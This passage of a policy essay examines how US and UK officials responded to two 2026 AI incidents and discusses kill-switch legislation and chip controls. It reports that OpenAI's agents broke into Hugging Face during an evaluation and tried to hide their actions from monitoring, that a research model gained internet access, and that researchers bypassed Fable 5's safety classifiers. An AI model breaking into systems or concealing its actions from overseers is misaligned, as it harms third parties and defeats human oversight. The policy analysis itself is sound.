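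These problems don't count strongly against rules on developers, since legislators could address most of them with more rules of the same kind, such as requirements for monitoring that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, tamper-proof logs and quick access for investigators. But the claimed advantages of this approach mostly depend on duties that American law does not yet impose.

### Incidents without a reachable developer

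All of this assumes that someone can find the developer and that the developer still controls the model. Suppose the hospital attackers had downloaded an open-weight model, altered it, and run it on their own machines. The developer would have no account to close and no logs to hand over, and might be a foreign company that ignores American subpoenas. Governor Kathy Hochul's signing memo for the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer to describe the limits of its own knowledge when it reports on a model that an unaffiliated party has modified. Such a report might not tell officials much. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", since anyone can already download countless open models, many of them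 from overseas.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based rules may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread far beyond the largest firms, and they admit they have no "very good answer" for systems behind the frontier. If a manageable number of smaller companies made the dangerous models, a separate entity-based law could cover them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this would last. Governments might then restrict who may use or possess powerful models, which they warn would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. Such restrictions would also be hard to enforce without some control over hardware, so they could lead governments back towards chip rules.

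They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. This view predicts a different response, but they argue that the defenders would need frontier models themselves, so the companies that build those models would still need regulating. Reports from those companies could also give hospitals early warning of what attackers with open models may soon be able to do. Agencies would have to pass the warnings on, though, and Arnold and Llerena note that some of the state laws restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of their models.

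## The case that an incident would lead to neither

A government could also respond to an incident without regulating chips or putting serious new duties on AI companies. After the hospital attack, it could pay for better hospital security, hold a few hearings and move on, or decide that the country needs stronger AI to defend itself.

### Hardening the targets

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University make the fullest case for strengthening the targets attackers might hit. They call this resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They proposed it as the main approach to catastrophic AI risk in *AI as Normal Technology* and defend it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, both published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

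Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting access to AI mainly because everything then depends on one chokepoint. Aguirre compared large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, but they think AI has no such physical bottleneck, because the core techniques are well known and rivals can match the leading models within months. They see US export controls on chips as a modest and reasonable measure that does little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. If restrictions delay that spread by only a few months, they argue, governments should spend those months helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix their weaknesses.

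The two sides are partly addressing different problems. Aguirre wants to stop companies from training far more powerful systems, which still takes an enormous number of chips. Kapoor and Narayanan are mostly concerned with criminals who use existing models. Their argument applies well to the hospital attack but rather poorly to a loss-of-control incident in a developer's own data centre.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software makers improved browsers and operating systems, patched faster and paid people who reported flaws. Automated tools have long found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them, so defenders used them too. They admit that the transition was painful, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites, and that government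 action might have reduced the damage.

Legislators can propose a sweeping law after an attack and settle for less. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a bill introduced by Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime.

However, Kapoor and Narayanan do not predict that governments will choose resilience. They say governments have neglected it because it requires legislators, agencies and local institutions to work together, which American government does badly. Acting against AI companies is easier because the president can do it alone, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, and it is morally satisfying because the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. This is a good explanation of why an angry government might go after the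 developer of the hospital attackers' model, so it is also a reason to doubt that the government would stop at hardening.

Many proposals for hardening also include rules on developers. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), covers disease monitoring, attribution and emergency response, but also makes recommendations about general-purpose AI models. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework has one part on developers' obligations and another on preparing society for biological and cyber threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). A purer example of hardening is a bipartisan bill from September that would direct CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to strengthen the defences of biotechnology companies. The sector has no critical-infrastructure designation of its own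 (Starks, 2026, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*).

### Twenty years of DNA screening

Hardening is probably not the easy option, since the United States still has no law on DNA screening. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the idea back to 2002, when researchers in New York made a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed screening every order. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a short piece of the smallpox genome for delivery to a house in London. That December a federal advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and suggested tying federal research money to the use of suppliers that complied.

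The officials who took up the recommendations preferred voluntary guidelines, which they could update more easily than a statute and enact without creating a regulator. The government issued the guidelines in 2010 but did not tie research money to screening until 2024, and a year later President Trump ordered a replacement for that framework. NTI reports that the replacement was issued in November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. By then almost 21 years will have passed since the advisory board's report.

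Support for a law requiring nucleic acid synthesis screening is very broad. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined DNA manufacturers, biologists and former national security officials in asking Congress to act that session, in the Foundation for American Innovation's letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Kapoor also signed it.

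Congress has not done so. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January, and Hopkins calls it the first bipartisan bill to require screening by private firms. House members introduced a similar bill on 31 August, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither has become law, and NTI now hopes for a combined version early in the next Congress, which begins in January. A weaker bill, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, reached the House floor schedule in July. According to the House Science Committee's summary, it would strengthen biosecurity "without regulation" by supporting voluntary standards.

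Hopkins counts 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018, and sees this as evidence of an open policy window. But most of the 18 are reports, letters, strategies and bills, and the ones with force came from the White House, where a later president can undo them. I expect a biological attack would change this quickly, since the legislation is already written and the industry wants it, but without an attack, even a cheap and popular safeguard has not become law.

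The November policy also requires new benchtop DNA synthesisers to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This control is quite similar to a renewable licence on a chip, and it shows that officials will accept locks on machines in at least some cases. The lock is easier to justify on a synthesiser because the sequence shows what the customer is making, whereas it is hard to tell a chip's purpose from its arithmetic. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rule covers only new machines and leaves many older ones in use, 王 reports. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness.

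### Harm that few people feel

One explanation for the stalled DNA bills is that no bioterrorist has recently exploited the gap. Some people who want stricter AI rules reason the same way about AI incidents. They think legislators accept the burdens of a new rule when enough people have felt the harm it is meant to prevent, and that a technically alarming event with few victims won't persuade them.

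The main example for this view is the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company. Most people could regard that as the industry's own problem. They care much more about data centres, because they can see them being built near their homes. If the agents had broken into an airport, a government agency or a hospital, and inconvenienced the public even slightly, the victim would probably have sued OpenAI and the case would have stayed in the news. On this account, people would have demanded at least higher standards for transparency, incident reporting, control and liability.

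This seems right to me, but all of those demands concern developers. The counterfactual explains why the actual incident produced a limited response, but it gives no reason to think that a worse one would lead Congress to mandate anything about chips. The break-in also had more effect than "nobody felt it" suggests, since it led to California's lawsuit and the governor's recommendations.

Governments sometimes regulate before many people have felt the harm. For example, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer largely because the most active industry lobby had found substitutes that cost little to adopt. A requirement for cheap location checks on exported chips might pass for similar reasons. A general mandate would cost chip owners much more and would probably need more public anger.

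Harm that people feel can also turn them against a policy. Governments imposed severe restrictions early in the COVID-19 pandemic because officials saw deaths rising. Many people later remembered the restrictions more vividly than the illness they had prevented, and support for pandemic preparedness fell.

Governments may also never hear about incidents that cause no noticeable harm. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, reports that AI incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits.

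### The warning-shot debate

People worried about advanced AI have argued for years over whether a "warning shot", a frightening but survivable event, would make governments act. Nate Soares, whose institute also employs Barnett, argued the pessimistic case in a 2022 forum post, *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. Since early 2021 he had been telling colleagues to treat the pandemic as a practice run for AI, with the test being whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. COVID-19 had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and the research had few defenders and little money behind it. Yet after much effort, advocates had achieved "approximately nothing". If governments couldn't stop this research, Soares argued, they would not coordinate on AI, where the commercial pressure is enormous and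 the danger is harder to explain.

The best reply in the discussion was that governments are good at some things and bad at others, so one failure is weak evidence about the next case. The US government already treats AI as a matter of national security, especially regarding China, and knows how to impose sanctions, subsidise computing and threaten to break up large companies. Getting it to do more of this may be easier than getting it to stop funding a few virologists. Others cited nuclear non-proliferation as something harder that governments had managed, although both superpowers wanted it and could coerce smaller states. One participant recalled research suggesting that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. If so, a profitable technology would probably be hard to ban.

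Soares's test looks less one-sided since the White House issued a policy on high-risk biological research in July 2026. The director of the National Institutes of Health described dangerous gain-of-function research as belonging to a category "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). But the policy came more than six years after the pandemic began, and it is one country's executive policy, far short of the global ban Soares had in mind.

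According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy also does not prohibit purely computational research, including work on models that could help design new biological agents, unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a country of concern. The November screening policy puts no clear duty on the developers of AI design tools. Both policies are evidence that officials worried about AI and biology will tighten rules on laboratories and suppliers first.

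I think the events of 2026 weaken the claim that governments never learn from a warning. They weaken Soares's comparison less, because nobody was making billions of dollars from gain-of-function research.

### Rivalry with China

The White House has resisted most AI regulation by citing the need to beat China. An incident might strengthen this position. If an American company's agents can break into a well-run platform, officials may assume that Chinese agents can too, and conclude that American defenders urgently need better models. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, argues more generally that the United States "must not decelerate our defensive capabilities as our adversaries accelerate their offensive ones".

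The obvious precedent for a shock that makes a country accelerate is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957. Americans had known vaguely about Soviet advances in bombs and missiles, but the satellite alarmed them. Within a year Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled, according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*.

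Sputnik was a rival's success, which is a different sort of shock from an American company's accident. The precedent fits best if investigators trace the hospital attack to China. If they trace it to a careless firm in California, it would be much harder to justify faster AI development to the patients' families.

Rivalry with China also leads to restrictions. Cotton, who sponsored the DNA screening bill, also introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate. Hopkins describes how the discovery of an illegal laboratory run by Chinese nationals near Las Vegas led to calls for tighter biosecurity rules, especially for Chinese suppliers. The July research policy similarly makes an exception for computational work that is otherwise allowed but becomes a problem when a country of concern takes part. A Congress preoccupied with China could therefore refuse to regulate American developers and still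 require location checks on exported chips. Rivalry is a strong reason to doubt that an incident would produce a general mandate, but it may make an export mandate more likely.

### What each argument predicts

If hardening is the natural response, the first laws after a cyber incident should fund hospitals and utilities and impose security duties on them, and the first after a biological incident should make DNA screening universal. If the next Congress passes a screening law in 2027 without an attack, hardening is easier to enact than its history suggests. If Congress still hasn't passed one a year after an AI-assisted biological attack, Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the state of American policymaking but too hopeful about how much a crisis could improve resilience.

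If the felt-harm argument is right, who is harmed will matter more than how alarming the technical failure was. Another break-in between technology companies would likely lead to lawsuits and hearings, while a milder one that closed an airport for a day would likely lead to legislation. A strong federal law after an incident with no public victims would count heavily against the argument.

If rivalry with China dominates, an incident would probably lead to more federal spending on AI for defence, tighter export rules, and little new regulation of American developers by Congress. The clearest evidence against this would be a federal law that slowed the release of American models while officials still believed China was close behind.

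## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show which of these responses officials chose. In June, researchers found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's newest public model. The US government forced the company to take the model offline within about a day of hearing about it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Congress, the courts and OpenAI responded piecemeal over the next four months.

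Nobody died in either incident, and Anthropic knew of no harm that the June bypass had caused. The two cases are therefore better evidence of how officials tend to act and what legal powers they have than of what voters would demand after an event like the hospital attack.

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to ask for help with hacking.

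On the Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the administration that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

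The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and took effect immediately. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The order did not restrict American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

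Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

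In return, Anthropic agreed to find and fix weaknesses, work on standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It trained a new classifier that blocks over 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, though the classifier also refuses harmless coding requests more often. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a return to the earlier status quo, with closer cooperation between the company and the White House.

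The binding order lasted 18 days before the government accepted voluntary commitments in its place. It could do so because Anthropic was able to change its safeguards in two weeks. Companies could not comply with a requirement for new hardware that quickly, which is one reason to expect officials to try other measures first.

### Why Commerce could act in a day

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that particular transactions now need a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally controls exports through published rules that companies check their products against, but it can send these letters without proposing a rule or waiting for comments. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House hearing in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, don't have to sign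 off on the letters either.

The bureau has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They often come before broader public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce had used the letters mainly to control the chip trade, but in June it used one to control access to an AI model.

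The legal basis was thin. Lutnick cited two grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had ever supported a requirement that covered all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

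Commerce had also never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill's sponsors evidently thought the bureau did not yet have that power.

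Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the strongest argument for the order. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology, and Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation, and gain much of the original's ability. The essay argues that the same regulations do not count giving a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written three days after the order, found Commerce's authority plausible but the facts murky.

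No court has decided who is right. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An emergency order can achieve its purpose before a judge rules on it, so a doubtful legal basis may not deter officials from issuing another. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't voluntarily show their models to the government.

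The same letter would have a much stronger legal basis if Commerce sent it to a chipmaker, because advanced chips are physical goods that the bureau already controls. If investigators traced the hospital attack to smuggled chips, Commerce could tell Nvidia that it needed a licence for sales to certain countries, and then grant licences only for chips that could report their location. This would amount to an export mandate without a vote in Congress. But an export letter could not cover an American company buying chips for a data centre in Virginia, so Commerce could not use one to impose a general mandate.

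### What each side says about June

IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the export control order was "a last resort" after officials had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. Officials told Fox Business, for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company had brushed off their first warnings. Several sources also said the government had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the president's executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models.

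In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had done what the government asked, told officials about the release several times, and received their explicit approval. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. The company doubts that anyone can make a model impossible to bypass, so it argued that requiring this would stop almost every new release in the industry. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

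Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders ask every day. On 18 June two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade it to lift the order. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for assessing a model's risks or choosing a proportionate remedy.

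Anthropic has the better evidence on the severity of the bypass. It named the models it tested and what they reproduced, Moussouris reached a similar view, and the administration has offered no comparable public account. This doesn't fully answer the officials' concern, because a narrow bypass found within days suggests that someone might find a broader one, as Anthropic itself expects to happen eventually. It is harder to judge whether the company was slow to respond. An official said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat, while a source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

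The Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, so some observers suspected that the administration had singled it out. If so, the order is weaker evidence of how officials would treat another company. But OpenAI faced pressure too. Axios reported in June that an OpenAI model had gone through government reviews that the company called unsustainable.

The order also weakens one argument for expecting little or no action, which is that governments act only after harm is widely felt. It was the most drastic American restriction on an AI model so far, even though the bypass had no known victims. The same administration had scrapped its predecessor's controls on model weights in May 2025, saying they stifled innovation. A president who already has the legal power to act can do so with much less public anger than Congress needs, and this one used that power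 despite a general dislike of regulation.

Still, Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Officials who prefer private letters to published rules can respond quickly to an incident, but they are unlikely to then impose a standing requirement on every advanced chip.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the break-in. The company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

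Export law was a poor fit this time because OpenAI had not sold anything to a foreigner and the agents were working inside its own evaluation. The government had no equally convenient power, so the main response fell to legislators and lawyers. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Washington had been slow to act as of early September. In the same week, US officials were urging other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation.

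The AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a federal shutdown power, came first. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, and it has not become law.

On 3 September Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents. The standards would cover how to verify what agents do, test their security, keep tamper-proof logs and maintain a list of all the agents an organisation runs. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Palo Alto Networks and GoDaddy support it. This bill has not become law either, nor has one from Senator Mark Warner that would have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent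 bodies to vet companies selling AI agents. All three bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its session ends in early January.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry on 10 September. He sent OpenAI 16 questions, due by 1 October, and called its handling of the test "reckless" (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). On the same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information they could use to assess its models.

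Senator Bernie Sanders went much further that week, announcing a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). This is the response most likely to lead to a general chip mandate, because a government that paused development would need a way to check that companies had stopped. Barnett's case for monitoring hardware starts from the same problem.

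Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, largely on liability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Hawley asked why the law shouldn't simply make companies pay for the damage their AI causes. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said existing negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection laws might cover some cases, but criminal laws usually require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when the system acted on its own. He urged senators to consider strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was careless, for agents that cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a split over China that followed no clear party line. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that China would not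 slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents operate unchecked.

One of the witnesses was Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group had proposed verification hardware in *AI 2040* two months earlier. According to Liu, Kokotajlo testified about AI systems that build their successors, and the discussion of liability did not cover chips.

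Two lawsuits could bind OpenAI sooner than any of the bills. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued the company in a California court under the state's computer-access law. LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". California's attorney general filed the state's suit on 16 November. An injunction in either case would bind only OpenAI.

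OpenAI also restricted itself. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Both pauses are over. OpenAI said in a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This system is close to what the Kill Switch Act would require, except that OpenAI alone decides when to use it.

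### What the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) is a bill that covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at current cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system and offer it to others through a hosted service or programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

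Winter and Bullock criticise thresholds like these for going out of date as training gets cheaper. The bill allows for this by requiring the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to revise both definitions within 90 days and every year after that. DHS must consider how developers make their model weights available when it does this, so it could in principle try to cover companies that release open-weight models. As written, the bill would not cover the hospital attackers if they had run a downloaded model on their own machines.

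The bill would require a covered company to be technically able to stop the model running for users, cut off all access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. Milder steps would have been useful in June, when Anthropic could comply with Lutnick's order only by cutting off every user. The bill does not mention stopping a training run, though a broad reading of "shut down" might cover that.

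DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department didn't reply within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also appeal to the federal court of appeals in Washington within 60 days of the order.

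DHS could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. This means that a system has sabotaged a lawful shutdown instruction, hidden its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, gone out of control, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer or operator did not intend. The bill refers to a credible risk of catastrophe only in describing the graduated measures companies might have to build, although one supporter praised it for letting the government act when a system poses such a risk.

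Lieu and Moran said their bill addresses the problems behind both of the summer's incidents (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026), but it fits the Fable case badly. Amazon's researchers found a way to make the model answer requests it should have blocked, which killed nobody and involved no loss of control. They were also testing the model, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so DHS could not have used it to order Fable offline.

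The same exclusion makes it doubtful that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation that set them hacking tasks, so OpenAI could argue that everything they did was part of a structured test and no covered incident occurred. The government could answer that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents left when they entered another company's systems. This is probably the more sensible reading, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and a company facing a fine of $20 million a day would have good reason to argue that its agents' actions fell under that term.

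If OpenAI won that argument, it would not even have to report the incident, because the bill's 15-day reporting duty depends on the same definition. Otherwise, the break-in would probably qualify, because the agents tried to hide what they were doing, according to testimony at Hawley's hearing, and the definition covers concealment from a monitoring system even without deaths or large financial losses.

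The bill may also fail to cover unreleased models. The agents ran on two models, one of them unreleased, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The bill covers companies that operate a system and make "such technology" available to others. On a narrow reading, it does not cover a model that the developer has not yet offered to anyone, even if the company sells other models on a huge scale.

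The exclusion has a good purpose. Developers look for dangerous behaviour by provoking it, and they would do this less if every alarming laboratory result counted as a federal incident. The sponsors could protect this testing and still cover the July event by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

The gap exists partly because Lieu did not write the bill in response to the break-in. The copy on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Lieu had signed the House letter questioning the Fable order less than four weeks earlier, so the June dispute more likely inspired the bill. The break-in then made the finished draft much more newsworthy, and the sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement.

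This is what the idea of a policy window would predict, and it supports the case for having chip proposals ready in advance. Legislators can move within days if a draft exists, although the draft may fit the incident poorly. But a finished bill is not enough. Four months later, Congress still has not passed a bill that would cost chipmakers nothing, even though 86 per cent of voters support it in principle, according to a poll its sponsors cite.

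Under the Kill Switch Act, after a company confirms that it has obeyed a shutdown order, DHS would have to check through audits, system data, on-site inspection or other forensic methods. The bill would therefore rely on inspectors, rather than chips that report their own activity, to catch a developer that secretly kept a system running. The closest it comes to addressing hardware is a mention of reducing a system's "compute allocation", which the developer would do itself.

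### Britain's data centre clause

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" in an AI security or operational emergency. Ministers could then order the shutdown of a data centre or of the AI systems in it. Supporters intended the powers for a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

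Sobel's clause also predates the summer's incidents, since a copy was online by 3 June. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated new clauses to the bill on 16 June, four days after the Fable order and a month before the Hugging Face disclosure. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, which the press covered in early September. Kelly reports that he called them a "vital safety net" against a runaway system.

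The UK government proposed a different amendment of its own on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with details set in regulations after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises the breadth of the clause, which she says would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

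The two British approaches suit different problems. A power to close a data centre doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation, and ministers could use it on an altered open-weight model if they knew where it was running. Closing the whole building would cut off every other customer, perhaps including a hospital, so the option of stopping only the AI system is important. But closing a data centre in Britain could not stop a model that British firms use from servers in Virginia. The government's clause would apply to that model's developer, at least on paper, though it concentrates on inspection and learning from incidents.

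Neither version would bind anyone immediately if it became law, because both need secondary legislation. Under Sobel's version, regulations "may" grant the shutdown powers, so ministers would have to write those regulations first.

### How much of this involved chips

All the binding orders, bills, lawsuits and pauses described here apply to a model, a company that develops or uses AI, or a data centre. Commerce came closest to the chip trade when it applied an export tool to a model. Neither incident involved smuggled hardware, so neither strengthened the case for the Chip Security Act.

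Chip features would have added little in June. A location check would not have shown who was using the models, which was the government's concern. Regulators could have refused to renew the licences on Anthropic's chips, but that would also have stopped the company's other models, which the order did not cover. Anthropic turned off the two models in under five hours without special hardware. Chip features would have been of little use in July too, when OpenAI learned of the attack too late.

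Chip controls were unnecessary in both cases because the developer was American, officials could reach it by phone, and Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was wrong. A company that refused or lied, or a model with no company behind it, would be a much harder test of the alternatives to chip controls.

For Fable, the table counts days from 11 June, when Amazon alerted officials. For Hugging Face, it counts from 21 July, when OpenAI said its agents were responsible.

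| Incident | Response | Days | Level of rule | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 bypass | Commerce licence requirement | 1 | Model | Yes, for 18 days |
| Hugging Face break-in | AI Kill Switch Act introduced | 2 | Model and developer | No |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI's first training pause | 28 | Developer | No, voluntary |
| Hugging Face break-in | Stop Rogue AI Act announced | 44 | Organisations using agents | No, and mostly voluntary if passed |
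| Hugging Face break-in | Hawley's inquiry | 51 | Developer | No |
| Hugging Face break-in | LASST lawsuit | 70 | Developer | Only if a court grants an injunction |
| Hugging Face break-in | California lawsuit | 118 | Developer | Only if a court grants an injunction |

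## What earlier disasters did for compulsory safety devices

Train crashes, air collisions and bombings are better evidence than the AI incidents of 2026 of how legislators respond to mass deaths. After several of these disasters, someone was already proposing a device that the law could make compulsory.

### Why some disasters change the law

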